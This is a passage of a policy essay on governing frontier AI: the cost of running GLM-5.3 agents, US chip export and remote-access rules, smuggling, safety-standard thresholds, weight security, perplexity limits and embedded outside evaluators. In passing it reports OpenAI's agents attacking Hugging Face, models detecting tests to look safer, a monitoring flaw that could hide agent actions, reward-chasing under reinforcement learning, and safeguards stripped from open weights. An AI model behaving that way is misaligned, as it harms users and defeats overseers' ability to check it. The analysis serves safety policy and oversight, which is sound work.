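Based on the model's published design, the server has room for about 80 agents at once if each works with 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3* lists 78 layers, each of which stores 576 numbers for every token, for a total of about 45 kilobytes per token at 8 bits per number. Each agent would therefore need 4.5 gigabytes. If each used the full context of a million tokens, only about eight would fit. The real numbers would be somewhat lower because the software that runs the model also needs memory.

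The chips can do enough arithmetic for 80 agents. Z.ai says that models in this family use about 40 billion parameters for each token, which takes roughly 80 billion operations. If 80 agents each produced 115 tokens per second, the speed of GLM-5.3 through its online service, they would need about 5% of the eight chips' theoretical maximum. Moving data in and out of memory could keep each agent below 115 tokens per second.

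At an invented but plausible price of $3 an hour per chip, the server costs $24 an hour to rent, or 30 cents an hour for each of the 80 agents. A patient user can manage with much less hardware. The Italian company noze reports in *GLM-5.3* that one program runs GLM-5.2 on a machine with about 25 gigabytes of memory by reading most of the model from disk as needed, which is slow. At an assumed one token per second, producing a million tokens would take nearly 12 days.

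### Which attackers a limit on rented chips would stop

The US Department of Commerce issued a rule on rented computing power in November 2026. Data centres anywhere in the world now need a licence for advanced US chips if they provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips.

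With 750 H200 chips, a company could run 93 copies of GLM-5.3 and serve about 7,500 agents at once. The rule therefore limits the training of large models but does little to stop anyone from running one. It also applies according to who owns the customer, regardless of what the customer does. It would not have covered the French-speaking activist who used Claude to steal political records.

A stricter rule could make cloud companies check everyone who rents even a single server. The effect would vary with the attacker.

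| Who wants the compute | Likely effect of strict checks |
|---|---|
| A developer under sanctions that wants to train a large model abroad | Strong, because few data centres have enough chips |
| A criminal group that wants thousands of agents at once | Some, because a large order from an unknown customer invites questions |
| A criminal or activist who needs a few dozen agents | Slight, because one server is an ordinary order |
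| A group with its own server or stolen access to someone else's | None |
| A state with its own data centres | None |

Cloud companies could look for misuse as well as check identities. Goemans and colleagues suggest that automated systems could search for dangerous content and for unusual patterns of computing, and that a provider could inspect a customer's records only if both searches gave a warning. But they doubt that harmful work would stand out. A security firm that searches its own code for flaws and a criminal who searches someone else's may use chips in much the same way.

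### US chip rules as of December 2026

US policy loosened and then tightened within a year. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip, which is one generation behind the Blackwell chips, to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Officials had previously refused licences for such chips by default, but now they judge each application separately. The conditions in the Federal Register limit a seller's shipments of a product to China to half of what it ships to US customers, and require buyers to check who uses the chips remotely.

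By 11 May, the government had approved 879,868 chips from Nvidia and AMD for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*. If all the approved chips arrived, they could run about 110,000 copies of GLM-5.3. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) notes that none had shipped by May. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these older chips to China in the three months to October, then stopped selling them.

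The November rule on rented compute took effect on the 19th. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains how it works:

- Separate data centres that operate as a single pool count as one, so a company cannot avoid the limit by splitting its chips between buildings.
- Exporters must find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers. If the data centre can't or won't explain, the law presumes the exporter knew that the chips needed a licence.
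- Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates now generally need a licence, with some exceptions.
- Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt.

Data centres that already serve the listed companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also rescinded the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that the government never enforced.

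Congress may go further. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to add three measures to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Match Act would restrict chipmaking tools, and the Chip Security Act would require a way to track chips abroad. None is law yet. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026) reports that a separate bill, which the House has passed, would let the Commerce Department license remote access.

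### How much smuggling gets through

In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people who had allegedly helped divert servers worth at least $2.5 billion to China. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that all three worked for the server maker Super Micro. At an assumed $400,000 per eight-chip server, $2.5 billion would buy 50,000 chips, or 67 times the limit in the November rule. In October, the US Department of Justice announced another case in *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer Servers* (2026).

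The US government says it has charged 17 people in six investigations since President Trump returned to office, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Megaspeed is a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips and rented computing power to Chinese firms. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024 but did not add it to the trade blacklist until 23 November 2026. Prosecutors have announced no charges against Megaspeed.

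These cases are allegations, and nobody knows how many shipments the authorities missed. Still, the cases suggest that smugglers can move enough chips to train large models. A small group needs only a single server of eight chips to run GLM-5.3, and that would be much harder to notice.

Better tracking of chips could help. In November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can locate its chips for government audits. Nvidia and other members of an industry group had earlier called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

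### Amodei's case for controlling chips and distillation

Amodei is most worried that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. In his July 2026 post for Anthropic, he argues that without American chips, China cannot build more powerful models than the United States because it makes too few chips of its own. He therefore wants the US government to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to act against smuggling.

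He wants action on distillation for the same reason. He writes that distillation lets Chinese developers build much better models than their chips would otherwise permit, and can bring them within a few months of the US frontier. In his June essay, he adds that democracies should share chips with each other and deny them to adversaries, and that other countries could join the coalition by meeting its standards.

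Amodei's second concern is misuse by criminals or terrorists. He says chip controls help with it only indirectly, by slowing the training of models that US law can't reach, and he also wants mandatory safety tests. So even a strong supporter of chip controls doesn't offer them as a substitute for common rules.

The US government has done less about distillation than about chips. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the government had put no Chinese developer on the trade blacklist for distillation and had no comprehensive policy on it. Anthropic had meanwhile added its own technical protections.

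### Objections to compute controls

Controls may encourage the industry they are meant to hold back. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a politician who voted in 1998 to treat commercial satellites as munitions says foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. He sees the same danger with chips. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

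Huawei might have grown even without the controls. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s even when they could buy them, because China was trying to develop its own chips. Asianet Newsable's *Scott Bessent Says Trump-Xi Talks Did Not Address Jensen Huang* also quotes his view that China is probably "many years behind". Bessent was defending his government's policy, but if he is right about the orders, relaxing the controls would do little to slow China's chipmakers.

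Allies bear some of the cost of these limits. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year. Under the Match Act, the United States would first negotiate with allies and then impose controls on their companies if necessary. Holland & Knight points out that Israeli chip designers face immediate disruption under the November rule unless the US government has already approved them. An ally that suffers such losses may be less willing to join the United States in a safety standard.

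Small developers have mixed interests. A high training threshold would exempt them, but they usually rent their chips and would share the cost of customer checks.

Checks on customers also threaten privacy. Critics have called identity checks by cloud companies incompatible with privacy rules, and inspecting what customers do is more intrusive. A hospital or law firm may rent its own chips so that nobody else can see its data. Encryption that protects data during processing might allow limited checks, but Goemans and colleagues question whether monitoring on the necessary scale would be legally and commercially workable.

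The last objection is that controls make agreement with China less likely. Amodei himself says that safety testing has to be global to work, so the Chinese government would have to take part. China's commerce ministry calls distillation a common and neutral technique and has threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States uses it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

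Controls have not stopped the two governments from talking. In the week the November rule took effect, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, Bessent said in International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*. But agreeing on a principle is much easier than letting foreign inspectors into a laboratory. Amodei thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible because China would benefit from it too.

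### How much time compute limits could buy

Suppose export controls leave a developer with only 1/q of the leader's compute, while the compute needed for a fixed ability still falls threefold a year for everyone. The developer then reaches the leader's present ability after

t = ln q / ln 3

years. With half the compute, it is about eight months behind. With a third it is one year behind, and with a tenth it is about two years behind.

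By the same formula, the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI measured in cyber capability corresponds to the leader having 1.4 to 1.9 times as much compute. Chinese developers may well have a larger chip shortage than that and make up the difference through distillation and post-training. If distillation cuts the compute they need to a third, it offsets a threefold shortage of chips. Export controls therefore cause little delay unless developers or governments also limit distillation.

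The delay would also be gradual. Chen estimates that the chips Chinese companies already have could sustain their current operations for another six to 12 months, and expects the companies to have more difficulty when they need larger clusters for the next generation of models. So new controls would probably affect models released in 2027 or later, and would not affect attacks with GLM-5.3.

### Using compute to enforce a standard

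Limits on compute can't replace a shared standard, because they don't specify what a developer should test or when to hold back a release, and they barely affect people who run published models on one server. But they could give outsiders a reason to follow a standard they would otherwise ignore.

For example, governments could license large clusters only for developers that accept common safety tests. A company that wanted many advanced chips would then have to accept the tests, even if its own government did not require them. The existing rules provide a legal model, since the January rule attaches conditions to chip sales and the November rule makes exporters ask how foreign data centres check their customers.

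US controls currently depend mainly on where a company has its headquarters, so Z.ai can't earn better access to chips by testing its models more carefully. If it faces the same restrictions whatever it does, the controls give it no reason to adopt the risk framework it helped to write. A licence conditional on meeting a safety standard would give it a reason, but the United States would have to let Chinese developers that met the standard buy advanced chips, which conflicts with Amodei's aim of keeping China behind.

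This kind of enforcement would also weaken as China made more of its own chips, because a developer that can train on Huawei's hardware doesn't need an American licence. Governments that want to use chips as an incentive therefore have more to offer now than they will later.

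## Choosing what the standard requires and checking compliance

A government that offered chips in return for safety tests would have to specify the tests, decide which models need them and check that developers had done them. Anyone drafting another shared standard would face the same questions, and could start from what companies already promise. METR compared the 12 company policies available in December 2025 and counted how many contain each of nine elements.

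| Element | Policies that contain it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on release | 12 |
| Internal or external accountability | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| A timetable for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that try to draw out a model's full ability | 7 |

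The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had all nine elements, while Cohere's had four. These counts don't measure how strict each passage is, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. But a standard that required only the presence of all nine elements would add little to what those six companies had already put in writing.

### Which models to cover

Training compute is the easiest way to decide which models a standard covers, but it can miss important ones. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that, according to Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. A 10^26 threshold would have exempted most of a leading developer's releases that year.

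Tse and colleagues instead base the requirements on how a model's abilities compare with those of the best closed models. An open-weight model that exceeds them needs the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One that matches them needs standard tests, and one well below them needs only a simplified evaluation, so most small developers avoid the heavier requirements.

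However, a relative rule becomes looser whenever the frontier moves. Kimi K3 was just as able to attack small company networks after GPT-6 Astra appeared. Once a capability is widespread, a standard against misuse therefore needs to require testing for every model above a fixed level of ability. A relative rule suits a standard meant to slow the leaders.

A standard also has to cover models that developers keep for internal use. Anthropic includes internal models in its published risk reports if they pose significantly greater risks than the models it has already reported on. It automatically includes any model that it uses for large-scale autonomous research. Changes to a finished model matter too, and Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change to training, tools or the method of release.

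### What to test

According to METR's list, 11 of the 12 policies cover chemical or biological weapons, at least 10 cover cyberattacks, and 6 cover AI that automates AI research. Fewer cover models that deceive their developers or copy themselves to other computers.

A standard against misuse requires measuring how much a model helps people, which a benchmark of the model's knowledge doesn't show. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a simulated biological attack, in which novices work through the main steps, some with a model and some without, and testers compare how often each group succeeds.

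Such trials need many people. Suppose that 10 of 50 novices succeed without the model and 16 of 50 succeed with it. The success rate rises from 20% to 32%, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +29 percentage points, so the model might have helped a great deal or not at all. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, the testers would need about 200 people in each group. Developers could share the cost of a large trial more easily if they all accepted the same design.

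If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, testers have to assume somebody will remove the safeguards. Tse and colleagues recommend measuring what a well-resourced group could get an altered copy to do. They also want auditors to have the weights, because testing a model only through questions and answers can understate what it can do.

Few developers have reported tests of this kind. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of open-weight language models from 2025. Only the documentation for OpenAI's gpt-oss included test results for deliberately altered copies. Six of the ten mentioned removing unsafe training data, and none mentioned training the model to resist alteration or releasing it in stages. Some developers may have done this work without publishing it, and a standard could require them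 to report it.

The assumption also applies to closed models, because anyone who stole the weights could alter them in the same way. A developer that tests only the protected version learns how dangerous its service is, but not how dangerous a theft would be.

### Where to set the thresholds

A threshold based on how much a model helps people has to specify what they would have used otherwise. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons compares it with a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. The test in Meta's policy, as METR quotes it, is whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.

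If ten public models can already help a novice make a weapon, an eleventh still crosses OpenAI's threshold, which uses a 2021 baseline. It might not cross Meta's, because it enables nothing that the other ten don't. A shared standard with wording like Meta's would therefore require less and less as dangerous models became common. A fixed baseline date prevents this, though it also puts duties on developers whose models add little to what is already public.

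Anthropic now has four thresholds. For each, it recommends what every frontier developer should have to argue convincingly.

| What the AI can do | What the developer should show |
|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights |
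| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19 | The same is true of well-funded groups |
| Plausibly carry out sabotage, because people rely on it heavily and give it access to sensitive assets | It will not do so in a way that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Neither state-backed users nor the developer's own staff could use it to cause a catastrophe, and it is unlikely to cause one on its own |

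These recommendations go further than most company policies because they cover the developer's own employees, including its chief executive. But the table has no threshold for cyberattacks, the area with the best evidence that dangerous capability is spreading, so drafters who used it as a model would have to add one.

Tse and colleagues argue that thresholds should be lower for open-weight models than for closed ones. In an invented example, a closed model needs stronger safeguards once it scores 60% on some test, and alteration typically adds 15 points to an open-weight model's score. The equivalent threshold for the open-weight model as published would then be 45%. The right margin probably changes over time. Tse and colleagues cite research that found that the gap between protected and unprotected versions widens as models grow.

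They also take into account how well society can absorb the harm. The same model might be acceptable only where companies repair their software quickly. This is sensible in principle but hard to apply. Published weights reach every country at once, so the threshold would have to suit the places with the weakest defences, at least for harms that cross borders.

### Which safeguards should follow

For a closed model that could help with known biological weapons, Anthropic uses programs that screen requests and answers, exemptions for trusted users, and rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses. Users who run a model themselves can simply leave out the screening programs. Tse and colleagues therefore divide open-weight models into three zones:

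- **Green:** the risk is broadly acceptable even after people alter the model, so the developer can publish the weights.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with restrictions, such as a staged release or access for approved researchers.
- **Red:** the model crosses a line for unacceptable harm, so the developer suspends the release.

The yellow zone is the hardest to apply. A staged release ends with the weights public, and after that the model needs to be safe enough for the green zone. Staging can justify publication if it gives defenders time to reduce the risk, or if it shows that the risk is lower than the developer feared.

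Safeguards inside the model last only slightly longer than screening programs. *Open Technical Problems* reports that outsiders can undo the best protections added after training with a few hundred steps of retraining. Even if a model withstood thousands of steps, an attacker might need only minutes more and tens of dollars to alter it.

Filtering the training data seems to work better, because altering a model cannot bring back knowledge it never had. In one experiment the paper describes, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. It greatly reduced the model's knowledge of dangerous biology, and the effect survived much more retraining than other protections did. But the filter also discarded many harmless documents, and OpenAI's filtering for gpt-oss was ineffective, so results depend on how the filtering is done. A filtered model can still answer dangerous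 questions if a user gives it a textbook or scientific paper that contains the information.

Filtering is less promising for cyber skills. Finding and fixing flaws takes much of the same knowledge as exploiting them, so removing the dangerous material may also remove the useful ability. *Open Technical Problems* treats this as unsolved. Filtering may also miss skills that a model gains late in training. All of the hacking gains in Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came from post-training, after the stage that filtering usually covers. A standard could reasonably require filtering for biology, but for cyber skills it would have to rely more on testing the finished model and giving defenders early access.

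### How to secure the weights

Eleven of the 12 policies in METR's comparison include measures to protect model weights. Anthropic's recommendations start with precautions against opportunistic theft and rise to roughly the second-highest of RAND's five security levels for the second and fourth thresholds in its table.

The value of this protection depends on when an equally capable open-weight model will appear. If one appears after six months, a thief who steals a closed model's weights on the first day gets the capability six months early, and one who steals them in the fifth month gets it about one month early. Expensive security achieves little if another developer is about to publish the same capability. It achieves far more if a standard also prevents developers from publishing such models, which might be necessary for biological capabilities.

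Anthropic would base the level of protection on the strongest likely attacker outside a credible safety regime, so developers inside the regime would not have to guard against theft by one another. If a state or company joined the standard and its promises were believable, everyone else could therefore need less security.

### Who decides on release

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of its safety policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether a model can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must also approve the risk report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk.

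This exception becomes more important as capability spreads. Each strong model that somebody else publishes makes it easier for a developer to argue that its own release changes little. The argument may be true, but the developer profits from making it, so someone else should check it. Anthropic recommends that, across the industry, third parties decide which developers must make a safety case and whether each case is good enough.

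For open weights, the outside decision has to come before publication, because a regulator cannot recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

Developers can agree to stop at a threshold only if they measure capability in the same way. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes using perplexity. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Suppose two models each predict two tokens:

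- Model A gives the correct tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Its loss is (0.69 + 2.08)/2 = 1.39 and its perplexity is 4.
- Model B gives both correct tokens a probability of 1/2. Its loss is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2.

Model B predicts better, so it has the lower perplexity. A perplexity of 4 is what a model would get if it always had to guess among four equally likely tokens.

OpenAI measures its models' loss on its internal code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for that model. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, which corresponds to about 50%, but doesn't know what they will be.

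Under the proposal, developers would agree not to cross a limit based on perplexity and other measurements until they reached a specific safety milestone. OpenAI wants the first milestone to concern monitorability, which is how well people can tell what a model is doing and why. Developers now rely partly on programs that read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and one possible milestone is a successor to these programs. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date.

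### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). It calls loss an excellent research tool and publishes Anthropic's own figures, but argues that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The main one is that loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, which can make the model much more capable without changing its loss.

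IT之家 reports Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models. Anthropic scored the finished models' abilities with its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index combines many benchmarks into one score, using the same kind of exam statistics that CAISI uses.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
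| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 was more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.

Kaplan also objects that a limit would give developers a reason to manipulate their loss and could push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals.

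Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity leaves out gains from reasoning and is hard to compare between companies. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so outsiders can compare only the shapes of the curves. A common limit on loss would require testing every developer's models on the same text. The text would have to stay secret to keep developers from training on it, so an outside body would probably have to run the test.

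Kaplan's main objection is decisive when the concern is the spread of dangerous capability. A limit on perplexity would have missed GLM-5.3's gains in building exploits, because post-training does not change the loss of the base model. Monitorability matters when a developer supervises its own agents, but it would not have helped here, because a criminal who runs a model privately has no reason to let anyone monitor it.

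Perplexity could still be useful for pacing the leading developers. It gives an early sign of how strong a model will be, before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan prefers a combination of measures:

- capability benchmarks for finished models
- direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring
- estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research
- outside auditors inside the companies
- a waiting period before a developer uses a new model to build the next one

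A standard that uses several measures is harder to express as a single limit, but a developer would also find it harder to satisfy one measure while becoming more dangerous on the others.

### How outsiders can check

Government institutes can test a finished model without relying on its developer's figures, as AISI and CAISI have done. If the model's weights are open, they don't need the developer's permission. But tests of a finished model don't show whether a company monitors its internal agents or paused training when it said it did.

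In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic, with offices, badges and company laptops. Sam Altman called this a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same, according to the Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

In an earlier trial of such access, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to examine its monitoring system. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI said it had repaired the flaws affecting its live safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. The public received only a summary of the 61-page report given to OpenAI. The evaluators gave OpenAI the right to remove sensitive information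 from the summary, and could not independently reveal anything it removed.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced its first longer programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The programme involves Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

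Critics say this falls short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that the terms do not give them employee-like access.

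One term worth copying in a shared standard lets Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers know what it could not examine. Without this right, people may mistake a narrow inspection for a general approval.

Anthropic faced a similar problem with secrecy when it gave METR internal data and interviews for a report on how quickly its AI was improving, then removed much of the analysis from the public version. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. That is a serious argument when capability spreads quickly, since a safety report might help to spread it. A regulator or another trusted reviewer could read the full version and say publicly whether the missing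 parts change the conclusions.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on employees willing to tell them what to look for. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

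The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company may have good reason to punish a leak even if the recipient is a safety evaluator, and OpenAI admitted METR to its new programme five weeks later. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, employees who saw the dismissals may speak less freely to evaluators, which would weaken inspections.

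A standard could reduce the uncertainty by specifying in advance what employees may tell evaluators, and by sending disputes to someone outside the company. Anthropic already lets employees report breaches of its policy anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. But the reports go to people inside the company, so this doesn't replace a protected channel to an evaluator.

### Incident reports and safety arguments

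Incident reports can reveal problems that tests miss, such as an agent reaching another company's servers. A reporting rule needs a clear definition of an incident, because otherwise a company that reports every small failure will look worse than one that reports only disasters. Developers of open-weight models will know about few incidents, since they can't see how people use their models. Tse and colleagues suggest these developers monitor altered copies on public sites, share warnings with others and look at how people abuse comparable closed models.

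A published safety argument explains why a developer believes a model is safe enough. Anthropic prefers this approach to a fixed list of controls, which it found too rigid. It acknowledges that, with this flexibility, companies may differ greatly in what they consider a good argument. Someone therefore has to judge the arguments by common standards of evidence.

Anthropic's rules require an outside review of a risk report if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Otherwise, they require one only when a model has crossed the threshold for automating research and the public report leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to review whether it followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

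Some promises are almost impossible to check from published documents. Anthropic says it delayed a training run, but Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders never saw the original start date and will not see when the run begins. The critic accepts that Anthropic probably delayed something, because the company had also mentioned a delay in the prospectus for its share sale, where false statements carry legal risk. An evaluator with access to training schedules and computer logs could determine whether the run was delayed.

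### Signs that a standard is failing

A standard can stop restraining developers even if all its procedures remain in place. One warning sign is that developers change a threshold when a model reaches it. Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. In July 2026 the company specified that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI merely kept progress from slowing down. In November METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to three times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold already looked crossed.

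This is not clear evidence of bad faith, because Anthropic made the change four months before METR's report and the range includes values below two. Anthropic also admits that the definition has been hard to get right. But the company that would bear the burden of crossing the threshold also defines it and decides whether it has been crossed. A shared standard could let an outside body approve changes and apply the old threshold to any model already in training.

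An official test is also losing its value if models improve on it but not elsewhere. Developers may train on similar questions, or build safeguards that withstand only the attacks in the test. Models can also increasingly detect when they are being tested, which can make their behaviour look better than it is. Regulators can watch for these problems by keeping some tests private and checking whether a model's scores rise much faster on the public tests than on the private ones.

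Misuse may also move to models that the standard doesn't cover. If covered companies ban fewer attackers while the number of victims stays the same, the attackers have probably gone elsewhere or learned to hide. Companies' own records can't show which. Investigators would have to identify the models used in a sample of attacks, including attacks that no AI company reported. If uncovered models accounted for a growing share, regulators could extend the standard to their developers or to the companies that host them, or put more effort into defence where they couldn't regulate either.

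## Choosing how the standard is imposed

Evaluators need authority to inspect a company, and regulators need it to extend a standard to new developers. That authority could come from the developers themselves, an industry body, a national government or an agreement between governments.

| Means | Whom it binds | Time to take effect | Cost of breaking the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among developers | Companies that sign | Weeks | Criticism, and rivals may stop complying too |
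| Industry standards body | Its members | Months or years | Whatever members have accepted, such as fines or expulsion |
| National law | Developers that do business in the country | One to five years, or days under existing emergency powers | Fines, lawsuits or a blocked release |
| International agreement | States that join, and developers through those states' laws | Usually years | Sanctions, or the other states leave |

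### What developers agreed in September 2026

The Seoul commitments were an agreement among developers, and several signatories never published the policies they had promised. Two years later, the heads of the leading US laboratories tried again. On 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to slow the pace at which it makes models more capable, because AI was increasingly speeding up the development of its own successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within six to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

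Amodei's essay proposed three steps. Each company would admit outside evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on pace, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him the same day. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis also called the essay the "right path forward". The week before, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic scientist, had resigned, warning that companies were racing to build systems they might be unable to control.

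Seventeen days after the essay, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign. Each signatory promised four things:

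- controls on its models' dangerous abilities and on unintended hacking
- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to oversee all this

Nobody can enforce the accord in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides no common auditor and no single method of testing. The companies promised to meet regularly to develop standards. The text quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* leaves open whether governments should later turn the promises into law.

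By early December, evaluators had started work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, though with less access than the companies had first described. The companies had debated a limit based on perplexity but had not announced any shared limit on pace.

So developers can reach an agreement in weeks, and this one included xAI, which the Future of Life Institute had given a failing grade for its safety practices. But it left out the Chinese developers that publish the strongest open weights, and none of its four promises covers publishing weights. It may prevent accidents inside the laboratories, but it does little to prevent the misuse of published models.

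### How competition law limits safety agreements

The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal whatever the companies' reasons, and judge others by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition.

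Suppose three developers agree to delay their next models by three months. Their customers have to keep using the old models, and none of the developers has to worry that another will release a better model first. A court could treat this as a restriction on output and refuse to consider the safety argument. The developers would face much less legal risk if they jointly paid for safety research and each set its own release dates.

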